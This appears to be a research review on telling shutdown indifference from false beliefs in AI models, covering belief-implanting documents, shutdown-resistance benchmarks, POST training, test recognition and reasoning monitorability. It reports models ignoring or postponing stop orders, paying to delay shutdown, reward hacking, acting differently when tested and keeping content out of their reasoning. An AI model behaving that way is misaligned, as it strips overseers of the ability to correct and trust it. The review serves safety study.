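When asked directly, every version of o3 recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly. The models often did not mention it while coding, but later versions mentioned it more, which might by itself have widened the gap. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew over training, although very few answers from the earliest version qualified. They also searched about 80,000 answers for suspicions that somebody had planted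 the information. They found one case, but the search could catch only suspicions that a model wrote down.

A model's values can affect which beliefs it reports. After training on documents that gave the leadership and European law opposing preferences, the leadership-pleasing model correctly named European law's preference only 27% of the time. When the team trained it only on the documents about European law, it was right every time. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's to please the leadership. A low recall score therefore does not prove that the documents failed to teach the belief.

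A more demanding test is whether a belief shapes what the model learns later. Models that learn to *reward hack*, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored, can become misaligned in other ways. In some experiments, telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable prevents this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to get the same protection from about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws.

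After training on the documents, Llama 3.3 70B seemed to accept the view. It endorsed the view when questioned, applied it to related problems, and kept to it under challenge more than the original model did. But after it learned to reward hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models never trained on the documents. The documents failed to protect against misalignment and seemed to have increased it.

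Other documents did have the intended effect. They described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already make. After the model learned to reward hack, it judged actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations but do not easily override old ones. They tested one model in one training environment, and their result may apply less to plain factual beliefs, such as how often operators press a button, because "reward hacking is acceptable" is partly a value judgment. The finding is still a reason to teach a model about an invented button on an invented system, because the model probably already associates real AI systems with being switched off.

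### When the motive matters

Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval only to avoid being retrained. While the grader has power over them, both models act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the grader lost that power, the second model would have no further reason to please it.

A model might disable a shutdown button because it values running, or because it cannot finish its work once it is off. It is not indifferent to shutdown in either case, so a test of indifference does not need to distinguish the two motives. Predicting the model's behavior in new conditions may require knowing which motive it has. For example, if another copy could take over the work, only a model that valued running would still have a reason to disable the button.

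### The same experiment with a shutdown button

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains different beliefs about shutdown into copies of a model and compares how they treat their own shutdown. In one of Højmark and colleagues' coding tasks, the model could sabotage a script that was about to shut down its machine, but the researchers scored only the style of its code. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes instructions for grading whether a finetuned model resists a shutdown, with pleading, bargaining and asking for backups all counted as resistance. Like the ShutdownMod results, these grades cover what a model does once a shutdown comes up, not what it would do beforehand to prevent one.

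The experiment would begin with two copies of a model that has always left its button alone. One copy would train on documents in which nobody ever presses the button, and the other on documents in which operators press it in 30% of sessions. Both copies would then have a chance to disable the button. As before, suppose that the work is worth 10 with the button and 9 without it, and that an agent with only the normal utility gets 0 from shutting down.

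The table shows what each kind of agent would do. The deferential agent, from the earlier comparison, thinks its project has a 0.7 chance of being worth 10 to people and a 0.3 chance of being worth −5. The last column adds a third copy, which learns that a random timer presses the button. The numbers in brackets are the expected utilities of leaving the button alone and of disabling it.

| Agent | Taught that nobody presses | Taught that people press 30% of the time | Taught that a timer presses 30% of the time |
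|---|---|---|---|
| Normal utility, believes the documents | leaves it (10, 9) | disables it (7, 9) | disables it (7, 9) |
| Normal utility, still expects no press | leaves it (10, 9) | leaves it (10, 9) | leaves it (10, 9) |
| Indifferent | leaves it (10, 9) | leaves it (10, 9) | leaves it (10, 9) |
| Deferential | leaves it (5.5, 9 − 4.5 = 4.5) | leaves it (7, 4.5) | disables it (3.85, 4.5) |

If the original model behaved well because of a false belief, the second copy should disable the button once that belief is corrected. If the model was indifferent, the two copies should act alike. Finetuning changes the model's weights directly, so it might work even on a dogmatic agent, which assigns zero probability to a press and would not update on evidence that one is coming.

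The design could borrow the swap that Højmark and colleagues used. One copy of the model would learn that operators often press its own shutdown button and never press an unrelated program's, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Both would then train on the same number of documents about shutdown, with a similar tone. The documents should not suggest that the work will go better or worse if nobody presses the button, because even an indifferent agent responds to that.

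The experimenter could also use the unrelated program to check that the belief affects decisions, by asking the model to schedule an urgent job either on that program or on a slower one that nobody ever switches off. A copy that believes operators often switch off the first program should choose the slower one more often. An indifferent agent can pass this check, because its compensation cancels only the effects of its own shutdown.

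Finally, the experimenters should try the method on models whose attitudes they know. They could train one model to protect its work from shutdown and another to give up nothing to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button. They could then turn the first model into a false-belief agent by teaching it that presses never happen. If the experiment could not tell this agent from the indifferent model, it would not be useful on a model whose attitude was unknown.

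### If both copies leave the button alone

Indifference is only one explanation for finding no difference. Others include:

- The documents may not have changed the belief, or the model may recall it when asked and ignore it when acting.
- The model may be deferential. Only the copy that learns about the timer would reveal this.
- It may follow a trained rule against touching the button, whatever it expects to lose.
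- It may not see how to disable the button, or may suspect a test.
- Documents about frequent presses may have made it both keener to avoid shutdown and more mindful of its duty to accept it, with the two effects canceling.

Højmark and colleagues face a milder form of this problem. They say that on a new model they could not tell whether an absence of reward-seeking was real or the result of a badly designed set of documents. Haroen and colleagues likewise treat a change in behavior as evidence of a hidden inclination, but do not treat the lack of a change as evidence against it. Even a clear change may not show a new belief, since a model might just be going along with what it was told. Sutradhar and Roger therefore do not claim that their models believe new facts about their own situation.

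Suppose the experimenters rule out all these explanations except a weak belief. They let the copy that expects presses give up 0.1 units of work to disable its button, and it declines. If it thinks a press has a probability of 0.3, it must expect to lose less than 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33 units, from being shut down. But if the documents raised that probability only to 0.01, the loss could be up to 10 units, the full value of its work.

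Repeating the trial helps only a little. If the copy never disabled the button in 300 sessions, its true rate of doing so could still be about 1%. Indifference also requires the gap to be exactly zero. Højmark and colleagues are more confident in changes in a gap than in its absolute size, because small differences between the two sets of documents can bias the size. The method is therefore better suited to comparing how much two versions of a model mind shutdown than to showing that either is indifferent.

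## Shutdown tests and training for neutrality

Most researchers who study shutdown order a model to stop, or warn it that a shutdown is coming, and record what it does. This method is more direct than changing the model's beliefs.

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models a series of questions. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next question would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept answering questions.

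A test that warns the AI before shutdown resembles the first action in Soares and colleagues' model, because the AI can still do something about the shutdown. An AI that understands the warning and gives something up to prevent the shutdown is neither indifferent nor a false-belief agent. One that lets the shutdown happen could be indifferent, a false-belief agent, or deferential.

Thorstad asks whether such results support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad thinks most of the results for twelve of the models might even be evidence against widespread resistance.

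### Doubting an order and disobeying it

In ShutdownMod, the model receives an order to stop in the middle of a task, and someone may have planted that order. Suppose that, under the model's utility function, ignoring a genuine order is four times as bad as stopping for a fake one. The model should then stop whenever it assigns more than a 20% probability to the order being genuine. If it carries on, it may have assigned a probability of only 10%. Or it may have assigned 60%, but have a utility function under which ignoring a genuine order is less bad than stopping for a fake one.

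A signature check should make the model more confident that an order is genuine without changing what is at stake. Biyani and colleagues ran their tests first without a check and then with one. On command-line tasks, non-compliance fell from 47.5% to 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 29.1% to 3.9% for Kimi K3, both open Chinese models. For a third, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it rose slightly, from 6.7% to 8.5%. Much of the apparent resistance therefore seems to have come from doubt that the order was genuine. But the version with the check also told the models who their trusted operator was and listed stopping as one of their options, so it may have cleared up other confusion too. Without the check, the models kept working in 77% of the non-compliant responses without refusing or asking for a delay.

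Non-compliance after a successful check is hard to explain by doubt. It made up 11% of non-compliance on command-line tasks and 61% in the sessions from real developers' conversations. Some of these cases may be misunderstandings. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses the team labeled in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action that postpones shutdown.

The team worded its orders in six ways. None specified how much the model should value being shut down, but some changed what it could gain by carrying on. One was a notice that the people who requested the task had cancelled it and would not use the changes. Non-compliance was lowest with this wording in all three settings, even though it did not tell the model to stop. Another was a report of an emergency that needed the model's resources. Models that disobeyed it usually questioned whether the emergency was real,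 whereas models that disobeyed a notice of a scheduled shutdown usually put their task first. A warning that the model had nearly used up its budget sometimes backfired because the model treated it as a deadline and hurried to finish.

The timing of the shutdown order also affected compliance, apparently for different reasons in different models. On command-line tasks, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% when the order came near the start of the recorded work to 2.9% when it came near the end, largely because Qwen called fewer of the orders suspicious. On software repair tasks, DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% to 6.1%, and it claimed more often that the work was nearly finished. If the models' stated reasons are accurate, the delay changed what Qwen believed about the order and how much DeepSeek had to gain by continuing.

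A model may also comply because it is gullible and would stop for anyone, which does not show that it accepts its overseers' control. In tests without the signature check, the team hid orders to stop in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. The right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted orders, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

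### Training a model not to care when it shuts down

Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operators into never ordering a shutdown would get a perfect score on ShutdownMod. In a separate research program, Elliott Thornley, one of the team, aims to train agents not to do this and to test whether the training worked.

The program starts from the theorems about agents that prevent or cause their own shutdown. These theorems assume that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping that assumption. A *trajectory* is one possible course of the agent's existence up to its shutdown, and its length is how long the agent runs. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length,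 a condition called *POST*. For example, if an agent that makes paperclips will be shut down at noon, it would prefer making five paperclips by then to making four. But it would have no preference between either of these trajectories and any trajectory that ends at midnight, however many paperclips it made by midnight.

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. Training for POST therefore means training an agent to choose randomly between trajectory lengths and then do as well as it can given the length it chose.

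The reward scheme does this by paying less for lengths that the agent has chosen often. The agent goes through a series of runs in the same situation, without being able to remember its earlier choices or tell which run it is in. Its reward in run i is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is its score on the task, m is the highest score available at the length it chose, n is the number of earlier runs in which it chose that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

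If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, an agent that always does as well as possible earns 1 in the first run. If it repeats the same length in the second run, the exponent is 0.5 and it earns about 0.95. If it switches, the exponent is −0.5 and it earns about 1.05. Always choosing the same length therefore earns 1.95 over the two runs, while tossing a coin earns slightly more than 2 on average. Alternating would earn 2.05, but an agent that can't remember its last choice can't alternate, so the best it can do is choose at random.

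Dividing by m keeps the longer trajectory from earning more reward just because it allows better work. In one training prompt, a language model can choose to shut down after 50,000 steps with an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with one that scores 9 or 7. An ordinary reward would favor the 9 every time. Under Thornley's scheme, the 5 and the 9 both count as 1 before the adjustment for repetition, while the 3 counts as 0.6 and the 7 as 0.78. The model should choose randomly between the 5 and the 9 and avoid the 3 and the 7.

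### Measuring neutrality

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested the scheme on language models and on simpler programs that collect coins in a grid. It measured neutrality by the *Shannon entropy* of the agent's choice of length, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the lengths, where p is the probability that the agent chooses a given length. With two lengths, the entropy is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

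On new grids, the coin collectors scored 0 after ordinary training and about 0.75 after training with the new scheme. With the new scheme, they also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, 74% compared with 64% to 67%. The team suggests that choosing randomly kept them from adapting too closely to the training grids.

In October 2026 the team revised *Towards Shutdownable Agents* after finding that the order of the options had partly caused its earlier results for language models. It repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering. It trained four open models on 2,048 prompts, then tested them on 500 prompts about new kinds of task. Because the team estimated neutrality from eight answers per prompt, even a model that chose perfectly at random would have an average score of only about 0.9.

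The team also tested whether the models would pay to delay a shutdown, which none of the training prompts had involved. In one example, a model is writing a legal brief and has a 65% chance of shutting down early, with a brief that scores 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late, with one that scores 9. It can take an action that changes the chances to 25% and 75% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected scores are:

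- without the action: 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1
- with the action: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5

A model that maximizes its expected score will take the action, but a neutral model won't, because the action makes the brief worse at both lengths and otherwise only changes the odds between them. Another 300 prompts offered gains of only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table compares models after ordinary training with models trained for POST.

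| Model | Neutrality: ordinary, POST | Pays to delay shutdown: ordinary, POST | Pays when the gain is small: ordinary, POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03, 0.80 | 87%, 68% | 71%, 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02, 0.76 | 98%, 93% | 91%, 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06, 0.65 | 86%, 66% | 76%, 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04, 0.88 | 94%, 75% | 93%, 71% |

The training made the models' choices between lengths much more random, but it made the models only somewhat less willing to give something up for a later shutdown. In the main test, they still did so in most of their answers.

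General randomness might explain some of the decline, since a model that answered every question by coin toss would also sacrifice score less often. But it would still do so about half the time, and Qwen3-14B did so less than half the time when the gain was small. The trained models also remained sensible on other questions. They took the action in 95% to 100% of cases where it raised the score at one length without lowering it at the other, and in only 3% to 8% of cases where it lowered both the scores and the expected score. When the team made the untrained Qwen3-14B more random by changing a setting, its shutdown choices barely changed, but no setting made it as random as the POST training did, so this comparison is incomplete.

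### Adding a small bonus

An agent that chooses randomly may be indifferent or may have a *preferential gap*. *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier paper by Thornley, distinguishes the two. Suppose an agent sometimes chooses an early shutdown with a score of 5 and sometimes a late one with a score of 9. The experimenter checks that the agent prefers a 6 to a 5 when the shutdown time is the same, then raises the early score to 6. An indifferent agent should now choose the early shutdown every time, while an agent with a preferential gap will continue to choose randomly.

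A preferential gap is useful because, unlike utility indifference, it does not depend on getting the values exactly right. No bonus, however large, makes a POST agent prefer one trajectory length to another.

Real models are noisy, so one small bonus may not distinguish indifference from a gap. If each extra point multiplied the odds of choosing an option by 2.7, a bonus of 0.1 would move an indifferent model only from 50% to about 52%, which would be easy to miss. The experimenter should keep raising the bonus, because an indifferent model would increasingly favor the option with the bonus, while a model with a gap would keep choosing fairly randomly. The results above suggest something like a gap, since the models chose fairly randomly across hundreds of prompts with different scores. Repeating a single prompt with and without the bonus would be a cleaner test.

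### When every option could lead to any length

A competent agent is never certain when it will shut down. Leaving a button alone might give it a 60% chance of shutting down early and a 40% chance of shutting down late, while another action might give it chances of 90% and 10%. If it ever gave zero probability to some length of time before shutdown, it would be dogmatic about that length. Thornley therefore expects capable agents to think that every length is possible whatever they do.

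This invites the objection that POST is empty. If an agent never chooses between a trajectory that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long, it seems it could never violate POST, so every competent agent would satisfy it automatically. Thornley replies that the claim about overlapping lengths is about an agent's *credences*, the probabilities it gives to each length, not its preferences. An agent can think every length is possible and still prefer some longer trajectory to some shorter one.

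That preference can affect what the agent does. In the legal brief example, either option could lead to either length. An agent that wants the longer trajectory for its higher score has a reason to take the action that an agent with no preference between the lengths lacks. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions that a competent agent should meet, implies that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths. One of these conditions is that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds.

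The reply preserves the condition but makes it harder to test in a capable agent. If both options could lead to either length, even a neutral agent will reliably choose the option that offers a bonus at one length and is no worse at the other. The bonus therefore reveals a gap only if the agent believes that each option leads to a definite length, and a capable agent may not believe this. The observer would then have to rely on whether the agent gives anything up to change the odds of each length.

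### Neutrality or a belief that nothing will help

An agent's refusal to lower its score to affect when it shuts down also has two explanations. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, a POST agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It acts like an ordinary agent that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. If the agent writing the legal brief thought the chances would stay at 65% and 35%, it would expect the action to lower its score from 5.1 to 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 7 = 3.1, and would decline.

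A trained model that declines such actions may therefore have lost its preference between lengths, or it may have stopped believing that the actions work. The team's other questions don't distinguish these explanations, because a model with the false belief would also take actions that improved its score and refuse those that only lowered it. The training doesn't obviously reward the false belief, since the prompts let the model choose its own shutdown time, but the model could still have acquired it. An experimenter could ask the model how likely a late shutdown would be after the action, and check its answers against its decisions about another program's shutdown.

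Neutral agents also share some of the indifferent agent's faults. Thornley accepts that they might arrange in advance to resist shutdown after good news or seek it after bad news, much like the agent that built a mechanical arm, but expects them to do so only if they give up little. Thornley also accepts that POST does not guarantee that an agent's subagents will allow shutdown.

### Models that recognize tests

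A model could pass any of these tests by behaving differently when it sees signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that tests cannot identify a model's underlying aims if three conditions hold:

1. The tests cover only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible explanations of the model's conduct include some in which it responds to information correlated with being tested.
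3. Two of the explanations predict the same conduct throughout the tests and different conduct elsewhere.

The proof multiplies the probabilities of the tester's messages by the probabilities of the model's responses. Every factor is the same under both explanations, so each possible test record has the same probability under both, and repeating the same tests won't help tell them apart. The result depends mostly on the third condition, which already assumes that the two explanations agree on everything the tester can see. Such a pair could arise in practice if the model responds to signs that it is being tested.

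In a simulated example, a program crosses a grid with patches of lava. The 1,000 test layouts all have blue guardrails around the safe bridge, but in deployment, guardrails appear only half the time. One policy always avoids the lava, while another takes a dangerous shortcut when there are too few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs, both policies failed about 0.01% of the time in the tests. In deployment, the careful policy failed 0.02% of the time and the other 48%.

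Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. It gave the right label for every new request, but only 15.9% of the time when the announcements were reworded. This shows that ordinary training can produce a model whose behavior depends on a sign of testing, but it gives no evidence about how many deployed models are like this.

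When the signs that distinguish tests from real use are less obvious, a model's behavior can differ less between the two. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on this difference that depends on how much information the signs carry. For example, suppose tests and real use are equally common. If a sign lets a model tell them apart correctly 55% of the time, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most about 10 percentage points. If the model can tell them apart 75% of the time, the limit is about 51 points.

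Biyani and colleagues tried to measure how recognizable their tests were by asking two other language models how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average score was 0.95 for software repair tasks and 0.98 for command-line tasks. For tests built from developers' real sessions, it was 0.43 before the shutdown order and 0.79 afterwards. The second figure is close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave a separate set of transcripts from real use. These tests are therefore harder to recognize, at least for these judges, though the model under test might detect something they missed.

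### Seeing too little and seeing everything

More varied tests can narrow the gap that Santos-Grueiro describes. A single layout without guardrails might expose the reckless policy. An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone only when it sees signs of a test will reveal this if the tester manages to remove those signs. No finite set of tests covers every situation, but each new kind of situation can rule out some explanations of the agent's behavior.

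The ambiguity between belief and value can remain even when nothing is hidden. The paralyzed man's wife and the woman who valued money equally in both states would make the same choice on every bet on his recovery, including bets that have not been observed, so Santos-Grueiro's third condition does not hold for them.

The indifferent agent and the false-belief agent are in between. Testing them in more workplaces or on more tasks would not tell them apart, but testing them after the shutdown button has been pressed, or after they have seen convincing evidence that it will be, might.

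An agent that recognizes a test can also form a false belief about shutdown. Suppose an agent would lose 10 units from a real shutdown and can prevent one by giving up 1 unit. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance that the shutdown is real, it expects to lose 0.5 units by complying, which is less than the 1 unit it would give up by resisting, so it complies. A more realistic test might raise its estimate to 50%. It would then expect to lose 5 units by complying, so it would resist.

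## Evidence other than choices

Baccelli's 2017 paper describes four ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death. Baccelli argues that if an agent has no influence over an event, nobody can fully identify how likely the agent thinks it is without using preferences that go beyond choices.

The easier half of the argument rests on the devastated and downhearted husbands. They satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and even theorists who defend Savage's probabilities agree that no choice could distinguish them from the alternatives. Savage ruled out the alternatives by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state, but that assumption cannot be stated in terms of preferences among his acts.

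The cautious and ascetic husbands violate one of Savage's axioms, so their choices at least reveal a problem, and some theorists have weakened the axioms to accommodate such people. Baccelli responds with an agent for whom a sum x is worth x if one event happens, −x if a second does, √x if a third does and −√x if a fourth does. Methods that rely on choices alone have to compare the agent's preferences across states, and this agent's preferences in the four events have too little in common. Baccelli knew of no such method that could handle this agent, but he did not prove that none exists. His later work found exceptions among agents that do not maximize expected utility, but not among those that do. Tsakas's proxy method uses only bets, but it depends on an assumption about the wife's preferences that no one can check with bets.

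An agent with a shutdown button can influence whether the button is pressed, so the claim does not strictly cover it. But an indifferent agent treats the button the same way however likely a press is, so its influence does not help the observer.

### Supposing the odds

*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) describes a football fan who can watch a game at the stadium or on television. The fan's choice depends on both how likely rain seems and how unpleasant sitting in it would be. But before hearing a forecast, the fan can say, "I would stay at home unless the chance of rain were below 10%."

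At a 10% chance of rain, the two options are equally good, so the stadium's advantage in dry weather times 0.9 equals television's advantage in the rain times 0.1. Television's advantage in the rain is therefore nine times as large. This answer shows only the fan's values, because the probability was given in the question. If the fan then leaves for the stadium without hearing a forecast, the fan must think the chance of rain is below 10%.

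The general method uses the usual ranking of acts and a second ranking of *prize-state lotteries*. These lotteries assign stated probabilities to combinations of a prize and a state, such as a 15% chance of watching from the stadium in the rain and an 85% chance of watching from there in the sun. If both rankings satisfy the usual conditions for expected utility, the ranking of acts gives a number w(x, s) for each prize x in each state s, which combines the state's probability with the prize's value in that state. The ranking of lotteries gives the value alone, u(x, s).

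Karni and Schmeidler connect the rankings with a *consistency axiom*. In any single state that matters to the agent's choices, the two rankings must agree. Their scales for that state can then differ only in their zero and unit, so after adjusting the zero,

w(x, s) = c(s) × u(x, s)

for some positive number c(s). As w is probability times value, c(s) is proportional to the probability of s. Dividing by the total over all states gives the probability itself:

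p(s) = c(s) / Σ c(t)

The paralyzed man's wife makes bets that give products of 1.5 if he recovers and 0.5 if he does not. An economist asks her to suppose that his chance of recovery is one half. She says that an extra $100 if he recovers would then be as good as an extra $300 if he does not, so a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. Her values of c are 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 and 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, so her probability of recovery is 0.5. The woman who made the same bets but values money equally in both states would say that an extra $100 is equally good in either state. Her values of c are 1.5 and 0.5, so her probability is 0.75.

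The method also helps with null events. Suppose a husband choosing between bets ignores what they pay if his wife dies. If he still prefers more money to less when asked to suppose that she has died, he must give her death zero probability. The devastated husband has no such preference even then, which shows that he would not care about money but leaves his belief about the operation unknown.

### One hypothetical probability or many

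*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires the agent to give its preferences under only one hypothetical probability distribution, which the economist selects. However, a different distribution might lead to a different result. Suppose that when the wife imagines a 50% chance that her husband recovers, her answers imply that a dollar is worth three times as much if he does, but when she imagines an 80% chance, they imply that it is worth only twice as much. The first answer puts her actual belief at 0.5. The second gives values for c of 0.75 and 0.5, which put it at 0.6.

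Karni and Mongin (2000) compare the two systems in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*. They conclude that Karni and Schmeidler's original system guarantees a unique probability, but the 1983 system does not, because it depends on an arbitrary hypothetical probability. The original system has a single ranking of lotteries with all possible probabilities, so the same utilities must fit every answer.

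Karni and Mongin also consider agents whose choices fit a state-independent utility, as the wife's do. Even then, Karni and Schmeidler's method may give different probabilities from the Anscombe–Aumann theorem, a variant of Savage's theory in which outcomes are lotteries with known odds. For the wife, Karni and Schmeidler's method gives 0.5 and the theorem gives 0.75. Karni and Mongin hold that in such cases Karni and Schmeidler's probabilities correctly describe the agent's beliefs.

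To get a unique answer, however, an economist has to ask the agent to compare options it could never choose between. A choice between two lotteries that give the states the same probabilities is at least imaginable, because the agent could come to believe those probabilities. But Karni and Schmeidler also ask the fan to compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with sitting at home in the sun. Nobody can face that choice, because it would have to be both raining and dry. Baccelli calls such comparisons "impossible choices".

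Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine a real situation of this kind, but they think people can make the comparison. They point out that travelers who cancel a flight in bad weather and go by land change their own chances of survival, and so reveal a preference between lotteries with different probabilities. But this example depends on the travelers' influence over the event, and the method is most needed when the agent has no such influence.

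### Are the answers just words?

Many economists require any claim about preferences to correspond to observable choices, a doctrine called *revealed preference*. They can object to hypothetical questions as evidence because people lose nothing by answering them carelessly or dishonestly. Nau, as quoted by Baccelli, says that only "unsubstantiated verbal reports" reveal true probabilities.

One reply is that the answers have to fit the agent's choices. For example, the wife's bets would contradict a claim that she would want less money if her husband recovered. Another is that an economist who refuses to ask such questions still needs an answer to them. Savage's method assumes that the wife's utility is state-independent, which means that she is indifferent between having $100 with her husband well and having $100 with him paralyzed, apart from a constant that does not affect her bets. It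 is also not unusual for economists to consider preferences without choices. Rubinstein and Salant define *mental preferences* to include attitudes such as liking one season more than another, and attitudes to purely hypothetical situations.

These replies show that economists need some evidence of this kind, but not that they should believe any particular answer. The consistency axiom checks preferences within each state, so it can't check the number that separates belief from value, which compares one state with another. If the wife exaggerated and matched $100 with $500 instead of $300, the method would put her probability of recovery at 0.375, and none of her bets would contradict that figure.

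If a doctor later told her that her husband's chance was 0.5, the economist could check her answer by seeing whether she exchanged money between the two states at the rate she had given. This would work only if she believed the doctor.

### Asking a model to suppose

A language model can answer hundreds of hypothetical questions in separate conversations. An experimenter could ask it to suppose there is a 30% chance that its operators will press its shutdown button, and then ask whether it would give up one unit of work to disable the button. If its work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0, as before, an agent with only the normal utility should say yes and an indifferent agent should say no. A deferential agent would also say no, so the experimenter would need to ask about a random timer as well to tell the two apart.

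No amount of evidence will persuade a dogmatic agent that a press is possible, but the agent may still be able to suppose that it is and say what it would prefer in that case.

The answers are evidence of value only if the model fully accepts the supposed probability. If it treats 30% as 3%, leaving the button alone is worth 9.7, so it will say no and appear indifferent. It also has to answer from the values it acts on, instead of describing how a well-behaved assistant would act. The supposition must also leave those values unchanged, and it may not, since Yamin and colleagues' models became less willing to defer when told the correct chance of illness.

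As with the devastated husband, even perfect answers would reveal what an indifferent agent does not care about but not how likely it thinks a press is. The method infers a belief by comparing the agent's actual choices with its hypothetical ones, and neither set of choices depends on what happens to the agent after a press.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A model that leaves its shutdown button alone might write that nobody is going to press it, which suggests a belief, or that it does not mind being switched off, which suggests a value.

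A model's written reasoning can be ambiguous even if it is honest. An indifferent agent and an agent with a false belief might both start their calculations with "assume no press". The text is evidence of belief only if it shows how likely the model thinks a press is and that estimate affects its decision. It would be evidence of indifference if the model accepted that a press was likely, understood that it could prevent one, and saw no reason to do so.

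*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes how a model's internal computation relates to its written reasoning from how that reasoning relates to whoever monitors it. The reasoning might help a monitor predict that a model will disable its shutdown button without accurately explaining why. That would be enough for someone who only wants to stop the model, but it wouldn't show whether the model acted because of a belief or a value.

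The grid-world study by Okcu and colleagues gives mixed evidence on the first link. They interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move each time. Typically, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. When the reasoning also stated a decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Much of the reasoning therefore came after the model had in effect decided. But when the team gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its forced choices followed that reasoning, so the text did influence its choices.

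Written reasoning may also be becoming less informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies *monitorability*, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team expected.

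One of these changes is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous models that AISI tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most.

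Deciding whether to disable a button can be much easier than those problems. In the running example, the model only has to multiply 10 by 0.7 and compare the result with 9. The model may therefore have taken shutdown into account even if its reasoning never mentions it.

Models have also become better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, according to 凤凰网, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use, so the result does not show that models are hiding their views about shutdown. It does make reassuring text weaker evidence, especially from a model that has learned which attitudes its developers want. A model's statement that it needed to stop its operators from reaching the shutdown button would be more informative, because training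 would probably have discouraged such a statement.

### Probing internal states

Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a network. A *probe* is a small program trained to predict some fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Okcu and colleagues trained probes to predict where gpt-oss-20b was in the grid, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Before the model reasoned, in situations not used in training, the probes were always right about the key and the door and placed the model within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time. After it reasoned, accuracy fell to roughly 89% for the key and the door and 61% for position within one square.

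The team took beliefs from the probes and inferred values from the model's moves. Karni and Schmeidler do the reverse, taking values from answers to hypothetical questions and inferring beliefs. Both methods get either beliefs or values from a source other than choices.

With estimates of both, the team could measure what it calls the *belief–action gap*, the expected value the model loses by not taking the best move given its estimated belief. Suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the model is in one square and a 20% chance that it is in another. Moving left is worth 5 in the first square and 0 in the second, for an expected value of 4, while moving up is worth 3 in both. If the model moves up, the gap is 1.

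Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, although the beliefs that the probes found about the model's location became less certain. The model therefore seemed to act more consistently with its beliefs. But part of the improvement may come from the inferred values. The team fitted one set of values to the moves made before reasoning and another to those made after it, and the second set predicted the model's moves better.

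Probes like these are trained on the true state of the grid, so they show that a network contains information about that state, not that it believes it. This matters for a false-belief agent, whose activations might let a probe predict a press accurately even though the agent never uses that information and expects no press. Okcu and colleagues found that editing activations gave only limited control over the model's moves, even where probes could read the information well.

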